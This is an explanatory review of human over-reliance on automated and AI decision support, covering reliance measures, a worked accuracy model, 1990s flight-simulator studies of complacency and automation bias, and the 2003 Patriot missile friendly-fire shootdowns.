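# Reliance on Unreliable AI Advice in Human-AI Teams

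## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

A decision support system gives a person advice, alerts or rankings and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, recruiters and programmers all use such systems. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is the person who receives it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers have often called for a "human in the loop" in lending, hiring and healthcare, assuming that people can correct the machine's errors. This safeguard fails when people over-rely on the system, which means they follow wrong advice in cases where they could have decided correctly.

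A question from a trivia tournament shows all the parts of such a decision. The moderator asked a team to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The human players conferred and said nitrogen, which is right (boron has atomic number 5, fluorine 9). They then saw answers from two AI teammates. RodeRunner gave carbon with 93 percent confidence and an explanation with correct reasoning but wrong arithmetic. Magicarp gave nitrogen with 87 percent confidence. The players could keep their answer, take one of the others or come up with a new one. They kept nitrogen and earned ten points, which they would have lost by following the more confident AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 1,440 decisions of this kind from 23 experienced players working with 16 AI agents. Overall, when players and AI disagreed, picking the answer by the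 models' stated confidence did about as well as chance.

### Four outcomes

Any single piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it.

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct decision, if the person's own answer is right |

The players who kept nitrogen over carbon belong in the bottom right-hand cell. If they had switched to carbon, they would have given up a right answer for a wrong one, which is the plainest form of over-reliance. The definition's clause about what the person could have decided excludes some cases of following wrong advice. A novice who follows a wrong diagnosis she had no means of questioning ends up wrong, but she had no right answer to give up.

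Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice when following it would have improved the decision. In the tournament, Gor and colleagues found under-reliance in 3.9 percent of opportunities and over-reliance in 1.7 percent. The players were experienced competitors, some of whom had appeared on national game shows, so the ratio may not hold for people with less knowledge.

Psychologists and engineers described the same problems long before machine learning became common in offices and clinics. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), reviewing how people use automation, called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1 percent of healthy flights.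 In a thousand flights, the crew hears about eleven alarms, ten of them false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is behaving understandably, but it will also ignore the real one. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain.

This older work also distinguishes commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A pharmacist makes a commission error if she withholds a drug because the software flagged an interaction that does not exist, and an omission error if she dispenses a dangerous combination because no flag appeared. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* fits the pattern of omission. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew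 did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Automation bias and complacency are two ways people come to make these errors. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. People who use these terms loosely tend to leave out what the evidence or error rate warrants. Someone who rarely checks a system that fails once in a hundred thousand cases may be checking it often enough, and missing a single failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, an investigator has to establish how much checking the error rate warranted.

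### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Most later work has kept this distinction. Trust makes people more likely to rely on an agent but does not guarantee that they will. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on an agent they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice after concluding that it is the best option available.

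The distinction matters in practice because a questionnaire is much cheaper to run than an experiment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intention correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation at r = .425, which accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation also concerns following advice in general, and a person can report high trust in a system that usually agrees with her but be bad at spotting its mistakes.

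Ideally, reliance is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the accuracy of the advice in each case. Lee and See developed the corresponding ideas for trust, and their terms describe ways calibration can fail. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low functional specificity when a person holds one opinion of the whole system although some of its functions work much better than others. It has low temporal specificity when the person's opinion follows the system's long-run average performance and misses short-term changes.

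### Three measures and what they miss

Most experiments on the subject borrow a procedure from research on human advice, the judge-advisor system: a participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such experiments on AI advice and found this sequence in 20 of them. For numerical estimates it yields the weight of advice:

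weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A manager expects a project to take 20 weeks, a forecasting program predicts 30, and the manager settles on 25. She moved 5 of the 10 weeks between her estimate and the program's, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of zero would mean that she ignored the program, and a weight of one that she adopted its figure. The formula is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same. A larger defect is that it doesn't take the true answer into account. The manager scores 0.5 whether the project takes 31 weeks, in which case she moved too little, or 19, in which case she should not have moved at all.

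In a yes-or-no choice, the weight of advice can only be zero or one. Its average over many disagreements is what He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the system's answer. A related measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. Like the weight of advice, neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a system that makes ten recommendations on two-way choices, seven of them right. A person who follows seven of the ten has an agreement fraction of 70 percent, whichever seven they follow. If they follow the seven right ones and override the other three, their accuracy is 100 percent. If the seven they follow include all three wrong ones, their accuracy is 40 percent.

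Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that take into account whether the participant and the advice were correct. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both rates are needed, because the switching rate alone can show an improvement even when participants give up more of their own correct answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that participants who saw explanations containing examples switched to correct advice more often than participants who saw only which features had mattered to the system, but kept their own correct answers less often than participants who saw no explanation.

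Schemmer and colleagues exclude from these rates the cases in which person and machine agree from the start, because when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whom the participant relied on. They ask for a first answer partly because it matters ethically whether the advice led someone to abandon a right answer or she would have got it wrong anyway.

However, this exclusion can remove most of the data. If a person who is right 70 percent of the time and a system that is right 80 percent of the time make 100 two-way decisions, with independent errors, they will agree in about 62 cases, 56 of them right and 6 wrong. In the remaining 38, only the system is right in 24 and only the person is right in 14. At these rates, an experiment with 20 decisions per participant would give each person about three chances to resist bad advice. When there are more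 than two possible answers, the exclusion also removes cases in which the team finds a right answer that neither side started with. Gor and colleagues found that teams reached the right answer in 5.5 percent of the cases in which neither the players nor the AI had it at first. Schemmer and colleagues would class these successes as collaboration and leave them out of a measure of reliance.

Another objection is that asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is often unrealistic. In many workplaces nobody writes down an initial answer, and asking for one may change the decision, since people anchor on what they have already said. For these reasons, Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the task and the advice together.

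When participants give no answer before seeing the AI's advice, an experimenter can still split the results by whether the AI was right, and report how often people followed right advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in plain language raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But splitting the results shows that the explanations did not make people better at catching errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance.

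Separate rates for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice can still misrepresent reliance. Suppose a person never looks at the advice and is right 75 percent of the time on a two-way choice, whatever the system recommends. Her answers will match 75 percent of the right advice and differ from 75 percent of the wrong advice, so she will appear to tell good advice from bad even though she did not rely on it at all. Researchers can detect this only by recording her answer before she sees the advice or by using a comparison group without the AI.

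Experimenters still report final accuracy more often than any other measure, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. Reporting it is reasonable, but it shouldn't be taken as a measure of reliance because it depends on both how people use the advice and how good the advice is.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no experiment. Let a be the AI's accuracy on a two-way choice, f the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and g the share of its wrong advice that she follows. The final decision is right when she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice, so

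team accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)(1 − g).

The catch rate, 1 − g, is the share of the AI system's errors that the responsible person detects or corrects. Suppose she follows 95 percent of the correct advice and 70 percent of the wrong advice, and would score 75 percent working alone.

| AI alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 88.5% |
| 80% | 75% | 82% |
| 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 69% |

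At 90 percent the system helps her a good deal, but at 60 percent she would do better to switch it off. The break-even point is where 0.95a + 0.30(1 − a) = 0.75, which gives a of about 0.69. Some experiments have found that aids stop helping at a reliability of roughly 70 percent, but the similarity is not evidence for either figure, because the break-even point depends entirely on the three numbers chosen.

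In the top row, the team scores 88.5 percent, slightly below the AI's 90 percent alone, because the person loses 4.5 points by rejecting correct advice and gains only 3 by catching errors. Complementarity, a result in which person and AI together are more accurate than either alone, occurs in this example only when the AI's accuracy is between about 69 and 86 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any improvement over the AI alone. The team in the bottom row meets their definition because it scores 69 percent and the AI alone scores 60, although the person would have scored 75 without the AI.

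These calculations assume that f and g stay constant as the AI gets worse. A person with calibrated reliance would follow less of the bad advice as it became more frequent. To get back to 75 percent accuracy with an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, while still following 95 percent of its correct advice, she would have to lower g from 0.70 to 0.55, catching 45 percent of the errors instead of 30 percent. Whether people adjust in this way is an empirical question.

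The formula also helps to separate two faults that look alike in a final score. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows 80 percent of each, scores 62 percent with an AI that is right 70 percent of the time. She could reach 70 percent by following all the advice, with no better judgement. To score higher, she would have to learn which advice to doubt. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalise this separation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. They distinguish the loss from following advice too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell the cases apart. A warning that the system makes mistakes might reduce the first loss without reducing the second.

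### How support degrades

Degraded support is decision support whose advice is less accurate than it was, or than its user believes. The term also covers the complete loss of support. The formula uses a single number for accuracy, but accuracy can fall from 90 to 60 percent in different ways, and the person must respond differently to each.

When an AI system's errors are random, a person has no pattern to learn that would separate bad advice from good. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that they should then follow all of the advice if the system is better than they are on average and none of it if the system is worse, because judging case by case only adds noise.

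When a system's errors are concentrated in one type of case, a user can learn when not to rely on it. A system that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right 98 percent of the time on four fifths of its cases and 58 percent on the remaining fifth. A user who knows which fifth can handle those cases herself and rely on the system for the rest. If she knows only the average, she will trust the system even where it is barely better than a coin toss. People can learn such patterns, at least when they see results quickly. In the trivia tournament, teams silenced their AI teammates up to 30 percent more often on topics where the agents did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning.

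When an AI's accuracy drops suddenly, the person using it has to notice the drop in order to rely on it less. If they soon learn whether each decision was right, they should be able to notice a change from one error in ten to four in ten within a few dozen cases. But a recruiter seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, so she may see no sign of the drop.

Slow drift is even harder to deal with. If the AI in the worked example starts at 90% and loses one percentage point a month, it passes the break-even point after 21 months, but nothing in particular happens that month to mark the change. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance interaction by interaction, and few follow how it develops as a system's performance changes.

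Finally, if the system is withdrawn, the person must rely on her own accuracy. The example put that at 75 percent, but that may have been her score before she had the system, and it may be lower after two years of using it. None of the three measures would detect the change. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose regular "AI-off" tests, in which people do the task unaided, to track how fast their scores change. The proposal is sensible, but the paper supports it with a computer simulation that has skill loss built in as a parameter, so it offers no evidence on whether real skills fade or how fast.

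### More tasks, more subordinates

The cases so far have involved one person with one decision, one source of advice, and time to consider both. Span of control is the number of people, machines or tasks one person is responsible for at the same time, and it can widen in two ways.

She can take on more tasks. The number of errors that get past her is the number of tasks times (1 − a)·g. With the 90 percent system and her catch rate of 30 percent, that is 7 errors in 100 tasks and 70 in 1,000, provided she checks the thousandth task as carefully as the first. If the faster pace lowers her catch rate to 10 percent, 90 errors get through in 1,000 tasks. Her percentage score barely changes, but she answers for almost thirteen times as many mistakes as she did with 100 tasks.

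At some point, a user stops judging each answer and instead decides which systems to let act on their own. Gor and colleagues call this delegation and studied it in a separate phase of the tournament, in which an AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer. One agent buzzed in early in a question and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent for the rest of the game. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than a player with perfect foresight would have made them, by which time the agent might already have lost the team points.

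She can also take on more subordinates, whether people, advisers or machines, and then she must estimate separately how far to rely on each. The tournament's agents ranged from 30 to 80 percent accuracy, and their nicknames gave no hint of it. Suppose the person in the earlier example has two systems, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, each handling half of her cases. If she treats them alike, with the same f and g as before, she averages 78.75 percent. If she knows which is weaker and does its cases herself, she reaches 81.75 percent, but she then has to do half of the work.

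## The flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that the machine is doing it properly. Laboratory work on vigilance had already suggested that even well-motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge also expected operators to lose the skills they would need to take over, since they would rarely practise them. Her essay left open how many failures people miss, and whether they miss more than they should. In the 1990s, two groups of researchers measured this in simple flight simulators.

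### Watching the gauges while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. In the main one, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, both by hand throughout, while supervising an automated system that monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The system detected most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the rest.

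*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report to the US Navy, appears to describe the same main experiment, with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on while a pointer drifted off centre, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

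The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5 percent) for half of the participants in the constant-reliability condition, and 9 (56.25 percent) for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last two.

Both groups detected malfunctions well during practice, when they monitored the gauges manually. With automation, their detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, participants with variable automation caught more than 80 percent of its failures, while the detection rate of those with constant automation stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but did not reach the level of the variable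 group.

The Navy report explains this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and confirm that view each time it behaves the same way. If the automation's behavior keeps changing, they have no chance to form a fixed view. On this account, people lower their guard because the machine performs consistently, even if it doesn't perform especially well.

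In the other experiment, monitoring was the only task. Participants detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference, so the failures were not too hard to see. The effect appeared only when other work competed for attention. This also limits how much Bainbridge's half hour can explain, because people who had only the gauges to watch kept watching them well. However, they had several failures to find every ten minutes, more than the watchkeepers she had in mind.

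### A fallible aid beside reliable gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the other well-known experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They wanted to know whether people miss more with an automated aid than without one, which requires a group that does the same job unaided. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could fail in both ways, and that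 the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| No response to the 6 events the aid missed | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 65% | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7% | 83.7% |

The top row shows omission errors and the second row shows commission errors. Only one participant with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed every one. The 3 percent for the unaided group looks oddly low beside its 82 percent on ordinary events. The scoring may partly explain this, because on the six critical events Skitka counted any response, even an incorrect one, as noticing the event. She scored both groups this way, so the comparison between them still holds.

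The aid still helped overall, by five percentage points. Participants handled 94 percent of events correctly when the aid was right and 47 percent when it failed in either way. The formula from the worked example suggests that, if those rates and the unaided score of 83.7 percent had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once its accuracy fell below about 77 percent.

Participants made these errors even though they underrated the aid. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94 percent. A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed that they followed the aid into error.

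Professional pilots also followed incorrect automated advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which an alerting system gave a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

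### Three explanations

One explanation, for which the evidence is mixed, is that people attend to the tasks that seem to need it. A target drifts as soon as someone lets go of the joystick, while automated gauges seem to need no attention. The experiment in which monitoring was the only task supports this explanation, because the detection failures disappeared. But if Skitka's participants had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided group. Their tracking was not significantly better, and they rated the work as equally difficult.

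Commission errors need a further explanation, because a person given a wrong instruction knows exactly where to look. A participant told to press the reset button can check the gauges at a glance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues proposed that people use the aid's output as a shortcut instead of searching for evidence. They also found that pilots, describing their decisions afterwards, tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. This fits the shortcut explanation, since someone who believes the alert can assume the other cues were present without having looked. However, a pilot who had looked and misread the display might report the same thing.

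Skitka also suggested that people treat the aid as a colleague and make less effort, as they do in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. In one of the studies she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. In her own experiment, participants who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both omission (correlation .44) and commission (.66). They answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour rather than reporting its cause.

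Skitka's discussion seems to reverse one result from the same questionnaire. She writes that participants who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. In her table, however, errors correlate negatively with the share of events at which participants thought the aid had failed, so those who believed it failed more often made fewer errors. The table's result is more plausible, and the cause could run in either direction. Suspicion may lead people to check, and people who check will find more faults.

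### A second crew member and personal accountability

Airliners have two pilots, and Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first one misses. The 144 students in the experiment formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across both crew sizes, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

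Two independent observers should have done much better. If each misses 31 percent of events (1.85 out of six), both will miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, and the crew's omissions should fall to roughly 0.6 out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected such a drop, so the co-pilot evidently wasn't an independent check. Skitka had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to stand in for their other duties, so the result applies to a second person who is busy. A colleague who only had to watch the gauges might have helped more, judging by the experiment in which monitoring was the only task. A parallel NASA simulation with professional pilots found the same errors in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

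The experiment also tested some simpler remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect, and neither did telling participants that they must verify each one. Participants who were told that people over-rely on such aids, and who had the two kinds of error described to them, followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for the group with ordinary training. Omissions did not change. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research up to that point, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since the best-trained group still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. But the short explanation reduced that kind of error by about a third, which makes it worth including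 in training.

The evidence on accountability is more mixed. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable experienced professional pilots were during simulated flights, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only when they reanalysed the data, and it may simply show that careful pilots both feel responsible and check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a clearer effect among students, who were novices. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

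### Was it wrong to check so rarely?

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly and should look least often at those that seldom need it, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. Moray therefore reserved the term for people who check less often than the system warrants, and called those who check too often sceptical. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the design of the system may be at fault (quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*).

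This objection applies to the 1993 experiment. According to the Navy report, the experimenters told participants after practice to focus on the tracking and the fuel because the gauges were now automated. Participants who then neglected the gauges were to some extent following instructions. The experimenters also judged participants' monitoring by the failures they detected, and had no independent standard for how often participants should have checked the gauges.

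A rough calculation shows how such a standard would work. Each failure stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant who looks at the gauges at regular intervals of ten seconds or more will catch any failure that began in the ten seconds before a look. With two failures in a ten-minute block, each look has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. With seven failures, the chance is about 1 in 9. If catching a failure is worth the effort of more than 30 looks, the participant should look every ten seconds with either version of the automation, and if it is worth fewer than nine, she should not look at all. The two levels of reliability call for different behaviour only between those values, and the experimenters never told participants how serious a missed failure would be.

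In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson built a much fuller model of this kind of simulation and also found that the best pattern of looking was the same at every level of reliability. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, which one would expect to get worse as people settle in. Those participants did fall short of the optimum, however, which is most of what Moray asked critics to demonstrate.

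Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency needs such a standard, and their definition also requires that the lack of checking visibly harm the system's performance. They also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. On that view, counting how often a person looks at a gauge is not enough, because she can look at it without taking in what it shows.

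The original data can be used to test whether the constant group made a sensible trade by monitoring less, without deciding how much a caught failure is worth. The constant and variable groups had the same tasks and instructions, but the variable group caught far more failures. If the constant group had been making a sensible trade, it should have done better at something else, such as tracking or fuel management. The groups did not differ significantly in either, according to the Navy report. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) repeated the comparison with the gauges moved to the centre of the screen and again found poor monitoring under constant reliability, with no sign of a trade-off between tasks. These experiments were small (the 1997 one had twelve participants), and the extra checking may have taken effort that no score measured. Even so, the results favour Parasuraman's reading,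 because the participants with constant automation could apparently have caught more failures without doing anything else worse.

A later eye-tracking study supports the same conclusion. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. They spread their attention about equally over all three and missed more failures when the workload was high. If the displays had equally many events, the 70 percent display failed six times as often as the 95 percent display, so people who could not watch everything should have clearly favored the less reliable one.

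Moray's argument is even weaker for commission errors. Catching a wrong instruction takes only a glance at the gauge or map when the instruction arrives, whereas catching an unannounced event requires continually watching gauges that are nearly always normal. Skitka's participants received about 94 instructions, six of them wrong, so about one glance in 16 would have exposed an error. They followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions but missed only 41 percent of the unannounced events. If the effort of checking fully explained these errors, participants should have followed wrong instructions less often than they missed events.

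Moray's argument about design was stronger. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), a repeat of a classic experiment on how people watch dials, found that people look at a dial partly because its reading changes quickly and partly because it stands out. In the Parasuraman experiments, a failure of the automation did not stand out at all, and the green light kept signalling that everything was in order. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people into thinking that the remedy is to train the operator or change the procedure, which does not address all the causes of omission errors. Consistent with that warning, explaining automation bias to Skitka's students did not reduce their omission errors.

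## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had much less information to check the system against than participants in the simulator experiments, who could have caught most of the aid's mistakes by looking at a gauge or a map. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers, and its computer classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

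### The Tornado

The main public account of the first shootdown is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, was coming directly towards them.

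The computer had classified the track partly by its flight profile. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The crew also tried the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically in code, but they got no reply. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

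The crew had about a minute to decide. An operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, but the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence without asking permission. Asking would have been difficult because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

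### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts this episode as one of three friendly-fire incidents in the war.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. To get one, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s, helped assess the shootdowns for the Army.

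On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, according to a Central Command summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found White's aircraft and homed in on it.

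Central Command's summary gives a different impression of what the staff intended, describing them as needing to "quickly launch a countermissile" against the reported threat. If that is right, they made a commission error. If Hawley is right, the automation fired before the director had decided to. In both versions the order came from the battalion, unlike the decision to fire on the Tornado. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

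### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's way of operating suited this war poorly because it was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

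That way of operating would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If just one sortie in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the apparent missiles on their screens would have been friendly aircraft. The actual record was not much better. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft. As with an alarm for a rare fault, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the reports false when real missiles are rare.

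The RAF Board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado and did not rank them. For several, however, the Ministry of Defence summary indicates what the Board thought would have happened without them.

| If this had been different | The Board's view of the likely result |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF had replied | No missile classification and no launch |
| The crew had delayed firing | The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed |
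| The crew had understood the wider air picture | They would have been more likely to identify the aircraft as friendly |
| The battery had held the unencrypted IFF codes | A lower probability of the accident |
| Planners had allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries | The Tornado might have taken a different route |

Only the second row concerns what the crew decided with the information they had. The Board also criticised the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the instructions to aircrew about flying without a working IFF, none of which the crew could have changed that night.

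### How much over-reliance explains

The crew relied on wrong advice, but whether they over-relied on it depends on whether they could have decided correctly, and they had little other information. The computer had already counted the absence of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew interrogated the track and got no reply, they therefore learned little that was new, unlike a pilot who checks a false fire warning against five other indicators.

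The Patriot crew could have waited, and the Board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, waiting might have killed them. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. It is therefore hard to say that they gave the machine more weight than their evidence warranted.

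The case against the Army is stronger. Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles. Few friendly aircraft would be in the way during a nuclear attack. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use the mode. After using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it while cutting crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 working paper.

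Hawley's earlier article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), described two causes that the Army Research Laboratory had identified. One was "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to supervise the result. The other was "automation misuse" by the crews, including automation bias. The researchers traced the crews' behaviour to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

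Some evidence also suggests that operators did not trust the system blindly. A press article reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS report that operators at one battery saw spurious missile tracks and wondered whether the computer had generated them by mistake. Commanders' use of standby after the first shootdown also suggests that they had become more suspicious. But this safeguard did not save White, because it depended on everyone remembering which mode the computers were in.

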